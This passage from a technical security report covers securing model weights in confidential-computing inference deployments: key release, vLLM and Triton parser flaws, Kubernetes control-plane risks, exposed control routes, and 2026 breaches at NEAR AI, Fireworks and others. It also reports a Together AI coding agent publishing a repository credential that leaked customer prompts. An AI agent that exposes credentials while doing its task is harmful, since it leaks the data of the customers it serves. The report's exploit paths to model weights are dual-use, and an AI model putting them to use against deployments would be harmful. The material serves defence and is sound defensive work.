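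The platform operator can still switch the machines off or block the network, and the design isn't meant to prevent this. The provider can also stop the service by disabling the key. Nvidia expects a server to fail at startup when the key is disabled, so a running server might continue until its next restart.

Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a version tested with software from Fortanix, a security company. One Fortanix product verifies the attestation, and another stores the keys. The test machine was a Dell server with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 accelerators, which have about 816 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for the example's one-terabyte model. Nvidia also lists the H100, H200 and B200 as supported.

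The standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a common server operating system, lack parts that the host needs for AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs, so an operator has to install special versions or a newer release before production use. The verifier also needs Nvidia's current reference values for the accelerator. A site without an internet connection can keep a local copy, but once that copy expires, attestation fails and the KMS does not release the key.

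The location of the KMS is a more serious problem for the model provider. In Nvidia's procedure, the provider uploads the keys and the policy to a KMS on the customer's premises. This fourth placement is the riskiest for the weights if the KMS is an ordinary server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever hosts a KMS protected only by software policies can technically decrypt the weights. The customer already has the encrypted weights, so its administrators would need only the key.

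Nvidia gives the model provider control of the key policy and the customer control of the infrastructure. To enforce that division, the KMS would have to run in a hardware security module or a TEE that the customer's administrators could switch off but not reconfigure. The provider could also use a KMS outside the customer's premises, such as Fortanix's hosted service, though Fortanix would then be an indirect holder.

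## Moving input parsing out of the weight-holding process

A strict key-release policy keeps the weights off unauthorized machines, but the authorized ones still have to accept input from anyone with an account. Ordinary programs parse each request, turning text, images or video into numbers the model can use. A flaw in one of these parsers can let the sender run code wherever the parser runs. In vLLM's usual layout, that is on the same host as the weights, with permission to read them.

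### How a request reaches code near the weights

vLLM parses most input in its API server and some in its engine core. The exposure can extend beyond one host. When an operator runs several copies of a model side by side, every API server connects to every engine core, according to vLLM. An attacker who took over one API server could then send messages to all of them.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a running list of vLLM's security flaws, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) show that every kind of input has caused trouble:

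| Input | What vLLM does with it | Process | What a disclosed flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Splits it into tokens | API server | Crashing the server with certain text-only prompts |
| Chat-template settings | Fills in a template that joins the messages into one prompt | API server | Blocking all other requests for long periods |
| Structured-output rules | Compiles a pattern that the answer must match | Engine core | Stalling or crashing the engine |
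| Images, audio, video | Decompresses them | API server | Exhausting memory with an audio file of a few kilobytes |
| Links to media | Downloads the file | API server | Sending requests to internal services |
| Serialized tensors (arrays of numbers saved as a file) | Rebuilds the arrays in memory | API server | Corrupting the server's memory |

Downloading is risky even when every parser works correctly. The request comes from the model server, so it can reach places the customer can't. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* mentions databases, internal APIs and other model servers, which may lack authentication because nobody expected outsiders to reach them.

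### Four disclosed flaws

More than half of the nearly 40 vLLM advisories that GitLab lists for 2026 describe ways to crash or overload the server. Flaws that let an outsider run code are rarer, but they threaten the weights much more. The table covers three of these flaws and one that exposed files.

| Flaw | Input | Where it was | Login needed | What an attacker gained | Weights within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
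| vLLM prompt embeddings, November 2025 | Serialized tensors | API server | Basic API access | A crash, possibly code execution | Yes, if the code ran |
| vLLM video decoding, February 2026 | Link to a video | API server | None | Commands on the server | Yes |
| Triton, August 2025 | Inference requests | Python backend | None | Potentially full control of the server | Yes |
| vLLM file access, August 2026 | Reference to an image or audio file | API server | Whatever the API requires | Access to internal services and local files | Probably not in usable form |

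None of the advisories reports that anyone stole weights this way. In the example deployment, the gateway would limit all four attacks to people with a customer account, which is a weak barrier for a public service.

Prompt embeddings are the numbers a model uses internally in place of tokens, and some customers want to supply them directly. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), vLLM loaded these embeddings without enough checks after a new version of PyTorch had turned off its own checks by default. A malformed embedding tensor could make vLLM write outside its allocated memory.

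Fixing the flaw took three attempts over nine months. The first, in version 0.11.1, only turned the feature off by default, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) records that the check was still missing for multimodal embeddings until version 0.13.0. The check vLLM's developers then added relied on a process-wide setting that other work in the same process could switch off. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) reports that version 0.26.0 fixed this in August 2026, and rates the remaining flaw as a risk only to availability.

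The video flaw combined two mistakes. One was an error message that revealed a memory address, which reduced the locations an attacker had to guess from four billion to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*. The other was in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images, part of the general-purpose media libraries that vLLM uses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the pair 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An API key did not prevent the attack, because one endpoint accepted inference requests without it. Only servers with a video model were vulnerable.

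Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators had to upgrade to version 0.14.1. That version stopped error messages from revealing addresses in one part of the server, but GitLab later listed the same leak in the part that handles requests in Anthropic's format.

Nvidia's Triton Inference Server runs models from many frameworks. Its Python backend handles requests in one process and loads and runs the model in another, but the two exchange data through shared memory. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, shows that an outsider could read and write that memory and describes ways to use this access to take control of the server. It lists model theft as a possible result but withholds the details of the attack's last stage. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) rates the severity of one of the flaws used in the attack at 8.1.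 Nvidia released a fix 81 days after Wiz reported the problem. Operators could be exposed without knowing it, because models configured for other backends sometimes use the Python one internally.

The file-access flaw affected one model family, for which vLLM opened web addresses and file paths taken directly from the request, bypassing the restrictions in its usual media loader, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026). The flaw involved no memory corruption. vLLM can open the weight files too, but it passes whatever it opens to an image or audio decoder, so a weight file would probably produce an error instead of a copy.

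### Why a TEE does not stop these attacks

A confidential VM would not have prevented any of these attacks, just as it would not stop the pickle flaws, because the attacker works through software inside the VM. Attestation wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker takes over the approved software after the KMS has released the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic include parsing bugs among the ways an attacker could run code inside a TEE. They also warn about programs in the TEE that contact outside services, such as the KMS client. These programs parse replies that travel through the host, so a malicious host can attack their parsers without sending a prompt.

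Encrypting prompts all the way to the TEE makes it harder to move parsing out of the weight-holding process. The gateway can't reject a malformed video that it can't read, so all the parsing has to happen inside the TEE. An operator who wants to protect both the prompts and the weights can use two TEEs. One is a confidential VM that parses requests and holds no weights, and the other runs the model. Each checks the other's attestation before they exchange data.

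### Remedies and their costs

Operators can remove the parser for any input that customers don't need. In vLLM, they can set the number of images, videos and audio files allowed per prompt to zero. A text-only service loses no functionality this way, but the setting defeats the purpose of a model that accepts media (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2019*, 2026). Nvidia's Dynamo rejects all media unless the operator enables them (Nvidia, *vLLM Multimodal*).

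If customers do need to link to media, vLLM's security guide recommends listing the domains the server may contact and refusing redirects. These restrictions apply only where the code checks them, and the file-access flaw bypassed them. vLLM also limits file sizes, by default to 256 megabytes per download and 25 megabytes per audio file. These limits prevent overload, but an attacker can still exploit a decoder with a small file.

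For the remaining inputs, the protection depends on what an attacker could access after taking over the parser. The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Where parsing happens | What the attacker can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| API server, under the workers' account | The weight files | None |
| Separate process with its own account | Other services on the host, the operating system's kernel | Copying data between processes |
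| Sandbox on the model host | The few kernel functions that the sandbox allows | Startup time, maintaining the rules |
| Another host | Customers' text and media, whatever the model server accepts over the network | Extra machines and traffic |
| Another host that sends only numbers in a fixed format | Customers' text and media, a much smaller interface | Fewer features, slower streaming |

vLLM already runs the API server and the engine core in separate processes, but its developers did this for speed. They explain that one step of a small model can take as little as 5 milliseconds on an H100, so handling requests in the same process would hold up the accelerator. To make the separation a security boundary, the operator would have to run the parser under an account that can't open the weight files, attach a debugger to the workers or read the key. The two processes should also exchange data-only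 messages and, unlike Triton's, share no memory that the parser can alter.

A media decoder can run in a sandbox. It takes in a file and returns pixels or sound, so it needs no network access and almost no access to the file system, and the operating system can block everything else. Starting a new sandbox for each request also keeps an attacker from seeing the next customer's file. The sandbox still shares a kernel with the model server, so a kernel flaw could let the attacker out.

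Parsing input on another host removes the shared kernel, but decoded media take up far more space than the original files. A full-HD video frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at three bytes each, or 6.2 megabytes. At vLLM's default of 32 frames per video, that comes to 199 megabytes, which would take about 0.16 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit network. Shrinking the frames before sending them would reduce both figures. If the parsing host has no accelerators, customers also can't switch video decoding to the accelerator, a problem that GitLab lists.

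Some services already send images to a separate group of accelerators, but this doesn't necessarily move the risky code. vLLM's *Encoder Disaggregation for Scalable Multimodal Model Serving* describes such a group, which runs the encoder, the part of the model that converts images into embeddings. The separation is meant to stop one slow image from delaying a batch of text requests. The encoder has its own weights, so these hosts still hold weights, although an attacker who compromised them would get only part of the model. In Nvidia's Dynamo, the worker that runs the language model still processes video.

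In the strongest arrangement, the process that holds the weights handles only token numbers. vLLM's Renderer and Derenderer APIs, combined with a model server started with `--tokens-only`, come close to this. Parsing the model's output outside that process is also useful, because customers can influence what the model writes. GitLab lists a 2025 flaw in which the parser that looks for tool calls in the output could make the service unavailable.

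Streaming uses a lot of bandwidth in this arrangement if the front end has to identify tool calls or reasoning in the answer, because it needs the whole prompt again with every piece. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the vLLM project estimates that the prompt makes up about 99% of each message. If every piece contains one token and each token number takes six characters, the prompt alone takes up 600 megabytes over one answer. The project describes this as "a deliberately minimal first implementation". The operator can avoid resending the prompt by having the model server return text, but that puts part of the parsing back in the process that holds the weights.

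**Memory-safe parsers** can improve any of the arrangements above. Languages such as Rust check memory accesses, so an attempt to write outside an array causes an error instead of corrupting memory. These checks would have blocked code execution through the prompt-embedding and video flaws, but not the file-access flaw, because that flaw was in the program's logic. vLLM is mostly written in Python, which is also memory-safe, but it passes media and tensors to libraries written in C and C++. Replacing those libraries takes a lot of work, and the replacements may support fewer formats.

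### The example deployment before and after

Suppose the model in the example accepts text, images and video. The developer adds six front-end hosts without accelerators, each running vLLM's renderer in a confidential VM. Media decoders run there in sandboxes. The 50 model servers start in tokens-only mode and accept connections only from the front ends.

| Part of the service | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
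| Media downloads and decoders | Model host, indirect holder | Front end, token-only component |
| Tokenizer and chat templates | Model host, indirect holder | Front end, token-only component |
| Detokenizer and output parsers | Model host, indirect holder | Front end, token-only component |
| Compiler for structured-output rules | Model host, indirect holder | Unchanged |
| Program that receives requests on the model host | Indirect holder, accepts text and media | Indirect holder, accepts numbers and settings |
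| Image encoder and language model | Weight holder | Unchanged |

Before the change, one malicious video could give an attacker all the model's weights, because the API server's account could open the decrypted files inside the confidential VM. After the change, the same video gives the attacker control of only the front end, and they need another flaw to reach the weights.

The new classifications are correct only if the KMS does not release the key to the front ends and no one stores weights on them. In vLLM's sample commands, both servers start with the same model name. An operator who pointed both at the same folder could accidentally give the front end access to the weights, when it needs only the tokenizer and configuration files.

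The change also concentrates customers' text. An attacker on one front end could see a sixth of the traffic, whereas an attacker on one model host could see about a fiftieth before the change. Running more front ends, or handling each request entirely in its own sandbox, would reduce that share.

### What stays exposed

The model server accepts more than tokens, although vLLM describes it as "a pure token-in / token-out service". vLLM's request format also allows sampling settings, serialized tensors, the positions of images in the prompt and a free-form set of options for KV-cache transfers. The sampling settings can include structured-output rules. The model server needs these rules while it generates each token, so their compiler is hard to move out of that server.

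GitLab lists a 2026 flaw in this interface. The model server accepted image tensors and positions from any caller without checking them, as if they had come from the trusted renderer. An attacker who had taken over a front end could have sent the server arbitrary data. The boundary is meant to handle this kind of attack.

The model server should therefore check every message itself. Token IDs must be smaller than the vocabulary size. If an image takes up n positions in the prompt, with d numbers per position and b bytes per number, its data must be exactly n × d × b bytes long. For 1,000 positions, with 8,192 numbers per position and two bytes per number, that is 16,384,000 bytes. The server can reject any other length before reading the contents. The length check works only for plain arrays, so the operator would have to replace vLLM's serialized objects with a simpler format.

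An API key is not enough to keep other callers away from this interface. vLLM's security guide lists the interface's address both among those the key protects and among those an attacker can use without a key. GitLab lists another 2026 flaw that let callers bypass the key. The front ends and model servers should authenticate each other with certificates, and a firewall should block everyone else.

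Even a request that passes every check is still processed by kernels, the programs that run on the accelerator (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). Customers influence the size and contents of the arrays these programs process. GitLab describes a 2026 flaw in which a number grew too large for its allotted space and one customer received part or all of another's answer. In another flaw, a kernel left part of its output unfilled, exposing the previous contents of that memory.

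Both advisories describe leaks of customers' data, not weights, but the weights are in the same accelerator memory, and moving the parsers elsewhere doesn't change what a faulty kernel can reach. The operator can test kernels with the largest inputs the service accepts and reject anything larger, although this may mean limiting prompts to less than the length the model supports.

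## Deciding whether the orchestration system is inside the boundary

A program that checks every request protects the weights only as long as nobody replaces it. In the example deployment, an orchestration system such as Kubernetes decides which programs run on the 50 model hosts and the six front ends. Someone who controls that system may be able to reach the weights without sending the model a request.

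Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A pod is a group of containers that run together on one machine, called a node. Administrators and deployment pipelines tell the control plane, a set of services that usually runs on separate machines, what to run. The control plane picks a node for each pod, and an agent on that node, the kubelet, has the containers started. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, a design for a confidential version of Kubernetes, point out that an ordinary node has no authority of its own to refuse the pods it is assigned. Middleton (2025), in *Does Confidential Computing work with Containers?*, writes that the control plane in effect has remote code execution, which is about as dangerous as any capability an attacker can have.

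### What Kubernetes can do to a weight holder

The table applies the risky permissions listed in Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* to a model server in a cluster without further restrictions.

| Action | Permission that allows it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model server's image | Creating workloads | A program of their own that receives the weights at the next start |
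| Attach a volume | Creating workloads or persistent volumes | Files on the node's disk, including any decrypted weights |
| Run a command or debugger in the server's container | Access to the kubelet's interface | Weights and keys in memory |
| Read the server's secrets | Reading or listing secrets | Storage passwords, and the key to the weights if someone stored it there |
| Move the server to another machine | Creating workloads | A copy on a node they have taken over |
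| Run a privileged agent beside the server | Creating privileged pods | Everything on the node |

Some of these permissions grant more access than they appear to. An account that can only list secrets can still read their contents. An account with read permission on the kubelet's interface can run commands in every pod on the node.

The example's list of indirect holders includes the orchestration system and the image registry. On Kubernetes, the list also includes the kubelets and any privileged agents, which can run code next to the weights, as well as the cluster's administrators, the deployment pipeline and every engineer who can change the pipeline on their own. The registry can be removed from the list if pods identify images by digest (a hash of the contents), because whoever controls the registry can then no longer substitute a different program under the same name.

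Confidential VMs do not change this result if each VM is an ordinary Kubernetes node. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, the company that develops C8s, explains that the attestation covers the kubelet but not the containers it starts later, because nobody knows at launch what those will be. Two pods on the same node therefore have the same attestation, and the KMS can't distinguish the model server from a pod that an administrator just added.

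### Keeping the control plane inside the boundary

The developer can accept that the control plane is an indirect holder of the weights and protect it accordingly, as OpenAI has described doing on its own Kubernetes clusters.

The developer can start by reducing the number of administrators. The Kubernetes project advises against adding anyone to the built-in `system:masters` group, whose members bypass every permission check, and against routine use of full administrator accounts. It suggests using a weaker account that can impersonate a stronger one when necessary. This prevents accidents, but an attacker who takes over the weaker account can also impersonate the stronger one, so the number of indirect holders stays the same.

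Requiring two people to approve changes to the pipeline takes individual engineers' laptops off the list, as with the build system, provided that only the pipeline can deploy to the model hosts. The pipeline's own account stays on the list, and constraining it requires admission rules, which check each object before the cluster's control plane accepts it. On the model hosts, these rules could reject unsigned images, unapproved settings, privileged containers, volumes from the host's disk and any pod that isn't on a short allowlist.

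But admission rules have gaps. Commands sent through the kubelet's interface bypass both the rules and the audit log. Anyone who controls the webhooks that apply the rules may be able to alter objects as the cluster admits them. Anyone who can relabel a namespace (a named section of the cluster) may be able to loosen its security policy. Accounts that can do any of these things belong on the list, even if they aren't named as administrators.

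Middleton describes Constellation, a product that runs each control-plane service in a confidential VM. This keeps out the data centre's staff, but not an administrator with a valid account. Customers who rent a managed control plane can get confidential nodes by selecting an option, but they then have to trust the cloud provider to control the cluster. The provider also has a control plane for the underlying machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that operators who can't log in to a service can still use this control plane to duplicate or reconfigure it, including its security policies.

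This approach suits a developer that runs its own cluster and mainly fears outsiders. It does not by itself meet RAND's SL4 condition that the TEE run only signed, audited code, because the control plane enforces the rules and its administrators can change them.

### Pushing the control plane outside

The alternative is to make that check inside the TEE, where the control plane can't switch it off.

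Confidential Containers is an open-source project that does this for Kubernetes. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts both projects, says that Confidential Containers explicitly treats the control plane as untrusted. Red Hat (2026), which offers the technology in its OpenShift platform, says an owner need not trust the host, the hypervisor or the cluster's operators either.

Each pod boots in its own confidential VM. An agent inside the VM checks the host's requests to start containers against a policy set by the workload's owner before carrying them out. The policy can also block `kubectl exec`, the usual command for opening a shell in a container, according to Nvidia's *Confidential Containers Reference Architecture*. The VM, rather than the host, downloads and unpacks the container image. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum (2024) explain in *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* that the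 usual method of doing this on the host would expose the image to the host.

C8s can also put the boundary around a single pod or a whole node. In the node version, a program inside the confidential VM intercepts every container launch and checks the image's digest against a signed list. The table lists what a hostile control plane could still do, based on the attacks Asad and colleagues consider.

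| What the control plane tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Replacing the server's image or adding a container beside it | The node refuses, because the image is not on the signed list |
| Moving the server to an attacker's node | The node fails attestation and gets no key |
| Reading the key from Kubernetes' secret store | The key was never there |
| Reading traffic between pods | The attacker sees only ciphertext |
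| Stopping the server, or never starting it | The service goes down |

The secret store needs particular care because the Kubernetes API server can always read its contents in plaintext. Encrypting secrets before storing them protects them if a disk is stolen, but not if the control plane is compromised.

Asad and colleagues call the pod version of C8s the default, while Confidential AI calls the node version its main mode of operation. A model owner should ask which one a deployment uses, because only the operating system's kernel separates containers on the same confidential node.

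The pod version suits the example deployment. Pods in separate confidential VMs can't share an accelerator, but each model server already uses all eight on its host. Each pod needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory. Creating a confidential VM through a cloud provider takes tens of seconds, which is short compared with the roughly eight minutes a trillion-parameter model can take to load.

Moving the control plane outside the boundary doesn't remove the need to trust someone. In C8s, the operator signs the list of approved images, so anyone who can use the signing key is an indirect holder of the weights. An owner who distrusts the operator has to keep that key. The service that verifies attestations is also an indirect holder. Asad and colleagues argue that compromising this service would not expose keys in their recommended mode, because it handles them only in encrypted form. But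 it also signs the image list that nodes check, so an attacker who took it over could probably approve a malicious container and run it next to the weights.

### What attested code still depends on

The KMS needs to check the server's measured configuration as well as its image, because an approved image can be dangerous with the wrong settings. The control plane normally supplies environment variables, and one of them switches on vLLM's development mode. If the KMS checked only the image, a hostile control plane could start the approved server in development mode and use that mode to extract the weights.

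Nvidia warns that environment variables and configuration files from the orchestrator remain untrusted unless the owner provides them as sealed secrets. Volumes carry a similar risk. vLLM doesn't check its cache of compiled code, so a control plane that chose what to mount as that cache could choose what the server ran. In Confidential AI's design, a pod with the right image but different arguments gets the encrypted weights but not the key. Owners should also withhold the key when the environment variables or volumes differ.

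Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum let users decide whether anyone may start new processes, such as a remote shell, in a running container. If the policy permits this for debugging, the control plane is again an indirect holder of the weights. The node version of C8s checks the image when a container starts, so the owner also has to block commands sent to containers already running.

Attestation alone does not rule out the operator having remote shell access. *Is private inference real yet?*, an audit of private inference services, records that in May 2026 all the models hosted by Phala, a provider that was breached that November, ran on development images that gave the operator SSH access. The SSH settings were in the measured start-up script, so a customer's check would have confirmed that the expected software, including the remote shell, was running.

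Kubernetes routinely restarts and moves pods, so a replacement must pass attestation before it receives a key or any weights. The same rule must apply to model servers that copy weights from one another without involving the KMS. In C8s, pods must attest again whenever their certificates expire. A pod whose image the owner has revoked then loses its connection to the others, although it still has the weights in memory. If the certificate service fails, running pods continue until their certificates expire, but new ones can't join.

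Even with all three measures, the control plane can stop the service, so the operator needs spare capacity, ideally in a cluster with different administrators.

### Control routes on the model server

A model server has its own control functions, which can undo this work. Many exist for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly sends the server new weights. A public service rarely needs them. The table summarises the routes (addresses on the server's API) and other control functions in vLLM's security guide.

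| Function | What a caller can do | Protection in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Change the model's behaviour | No API key required |
| Adapter loading | Add a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour | Off by default, then the ordinary API key |
| Profiling | Record how the server spends its time, which may reveal parts of the architecture | Off by default, then no key |
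| Plugins that add routes | Anything the plugin's code allows | Off by default, then depends on the plugin |
| Control service over gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs | Pause or stop the server, start configured weight updates | Off by default, then no key |

The ordinary API key is weak protection for adapter loading, because any program that can send prompts with the key can also load adapters. Plugins need as much scrutiny as the server's own code. vLLM doesn't check for conflicts between routes, so a plugin can silently replace a standard one. Anyone who can install and enable a plugin is therefore an indirect holder of the weights.

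SGLang now rejects weight updates and similar requests unless the operator has set a separate administrator key, and the ordinary API key does not unlock them. Its developers don't say when this became the default, so operators of older versions should test whether theirs behaves this way. According to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*, the sister project SGLang-Omni has administrative routes that need no key by default, for backward compatibility. Nvidia's Dynamo offers SGLang's weight-update and profiling functions through its own server, where SGLang's default doesn't apply, so operators have to restrict access there too.

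### The NEAR AI breach

In November 2026 an attacker ran code inside a TEE at NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference on confidential hardware. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker exploited a vulnerability in SGLang to take over one inference server and went on from there to other parts of the company's infrastructure. The company lists four kinds of exposure:

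- The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users from a system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already deprecated. These were names and email addresses, with plan and balance information for some accounts.
- The attacker retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use a TEE.
- Two customers' API keys were in logs that the breach exposed.
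- On 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on the compromised server, including those in confidential mode.

NEAR AI found no indication that the attacker had accessed stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It revoked sessions and administrative credentials, took Private Chat offline and fixed SGLang on all its inference servers. It also acknowledged that the TEE could not protect against a flaw in the software running inside it.

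Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, gives a more specific account of the cause, based partly on NEAR AI's public configuration files. SGLang's weight-update route could turn incoming data into running code, so it was meant to require an administrator password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Only the company's proxy separated the route from the internet, and a flaw in the proxy let an outside request through. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November.

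Both accounts say the attacker got in through SGLang, but NEAR AI's report mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy. The missing password is the easiest part of Miller's account to check, because the configuration files are public. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), NEAR AI had not, by 10 November, named the affected SGLang versions or said whether it had told the people whose requests passed through the server. It also had not said whether those requests included chats from Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser.

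Outside reviewers had come close to finding the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, noted in August that the control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the flaw in the proxy and didn't notice that one route could run code. According to Miller, the software behind services like this one has had only one professional audit, which covered a single underlying component.

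The proxy's job was to pass on prompts, but it was an indirect holder because the route could run code as well as replace the weights. Knowing this would have changed the classification. An engineer who isn't sure what a control route can do should assume that it can run code.

NEAR AI's report does not mention weights. The company says its service runs open models, so a thief would have gained little by copying their weights. With a proprietary model, the same access would probably have exposed the plaintext weights without anyone having to defeat the TEE's hardware.

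### Counting who can change what runs

One test for both Kubernetes and the model server's own routes is to list and count every identity that can change what a component holding the weights runs. An identity can be a person, a service account or a program with its own credentials. The list should also include anyone who can give another identity this ability.

The table uses invented but plausible numbers for the example deployment and counts only identities that can act alone. It assumes the open control routes can run code. It leaves out the chip makers, whose signing keys would count in every column.

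| Identity | Unrestricted cluster | Control plane inside, protected | Control plane outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrators | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Engineers who can change the pipeline | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pipeline and registry accounts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Privileged agents | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Front ends that can reach open control routes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| People who can approve images or edit the KMS policy | 5 | 0 | 0 |
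| Total | 46 | 3 | 0 |

The zero in the last column depends on two-person approval for images and for the KMS policy. Any two of the five approvers could still release the weights together, which makes ten possible pairs. The developer should count these pairs separately from identities that can act alone, because an attacker has to compromise both people in a pair. Ten pairs are usually a smaller risk than three identities that can each act alone.

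The numbers depend on who holds which permissions, so if nobody knows how many accounts can edit the admission rules, the developer should find out before relying on the total.

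## What an attacker gains from components that see only tokens

Even if no single identity can change the model servers, a deployment still has front ends, a router and a log store that handle readable text. An attacker who takes over one of these but can't reach a weight holder or an indirect holder can't copy the model. The attacker can still read customers' text, sell access to the model and change the answers customers receive.

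### Customers' text and the secrets in it

Customers paste passwords, private links and whole configuration files into prompts. Coding agents, programs that let a model work through a software project step by step, often send such files automatically. An attacker who reads prompts can therefore often get into customers' systems.

The security company Dragos tested for this with canary tokens, which are decoy credentials and links that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the test uncovered breaches at three AI providers. Constantin (2026) writes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services between July and November. Each prompt contained unique links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts. If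 someone used a key, Dragos could trace it to the prompt it came from.

None of the three providers knew it had been breached until Dragos made contact, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent in a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to add new users. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

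Other leaks needed no break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the incident, describes marketplaces where the cheapest seller handles each request. Some sellers kept logs of the requests and tried to log in to servers that Dragos had set up for testing. A request may pass through several resellers before it reaches a model server, and each reseller can read the whole prompt and answer.

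Some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing. ZDR limits what an attacker can find in a log store, but it doesn't stop one who reads requests as they arrive. Providers can also break the promise without being hacked. The Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had saved links from forwarded requests, including some requests flagged ZDR, and had automatically visited some of those links. MiniMax switched the system off for the affected routes and deleted the saved links.

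OpenRouter, which distributes requests among many providers, responded to the study on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Some withdrawals were precautionary, so not all 125 are confirmed leaks. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

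Canary tokens, such as fake passwords planted in prompts, can only establish a minimum for how much was stolen. A thief who saves the prompts to train a model and never tries the passwords triggers no alarm.

Copies of prompts made for other purposes need the same protection as the logs. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers of the hosting company submitted in June and July. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had put samples in a private repository for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and someone downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials from security researchers. An engineer listing the components of that service could easily have left out the test repository.

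Encrypting prompts to a TEE prevents the gateway from reading them, but the answers must be protected too. Miller describes a flaw at Venice, a company that resells private inference. The key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote the field containing it every time. Anyone who took over the server could have substituted their own key and read the answers. The server was therefore a token-only component, although it appeared to carry only ciphertext. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

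### API keys and the resale of model access

An attacker can make money from a model without having its weights. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen keys to run models and sell access to them, while the keys' owners get the bill. Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, attributes the quick profits to the high price of scarce AI processing power.

Gateways are good places to look for such keys. Many companies run their own gateway between their programs and the model providers they pay. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports on a February scan in which Wiz found 3,074 installations of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, on the internet. Of these, 294 accepted the sample administrator key from the setup guide. Nobody had set a key on 191 of them, so they would have accepted any key, and the other 103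 still had the sample key.

An administrator of such a gateway can read every prompt and answer that passes through it, as well as the key it stores for each model provider. In its tests, Wiz also obtained the cloud credentials of the machine the gateway ran on. The February scan doesn't give a current rate. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz believes most were test systems or honeypots, traps that researchers set for attackers. Some of the February gateways may have been honeypots too.

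Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine platforms that disclosed breaches in October 2026, and three more that followed by early November. In the breaches with public reports, the attackers looked for stored credentials, especially those for AI services. Wiz could follow what happened to one company's key afterwards:

1. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone made a single call to check that the key worked.
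2. For four days, the key received only a small number of calls each day.
3. The attacker then tried one call to each available model, including models from several developers.
4. A few hours later, about 800,000 calls followed over thirty hours, until the owner shut the key off.

About 90% of the calls in the last step succeeded. The key's permissions let the attacker spread them over many regions, so the cloud's rate limits blocked only about 6%.

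*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's incident responders have seen charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Monitoring services that store customers' keys are exposed in the same way. SecurityWeek reports that after a breach at one of them, Braintrust, three customers noticed suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers.

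These losses can be large, but unlike the theft of weights, they end when the owner revokes the key.

### What attackers took from Fireworks AI

The breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, involved several kinds of data that news reports sometimes conflate. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the bulletin Fireworks published in October and its update of 9 November.

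| What attackers reached | Whose it was | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| API keys and tokens | Customers who had stored them for model evaluations | A limited number of accounts |
| Account and billing information | Customers | No payment card numbers |
| Chat transcripts | Users of Notion, a workspace app | Under 1% of Notion's workspaces |
| Datasets and incomplete model weights | Customers | A limited set of accounts |

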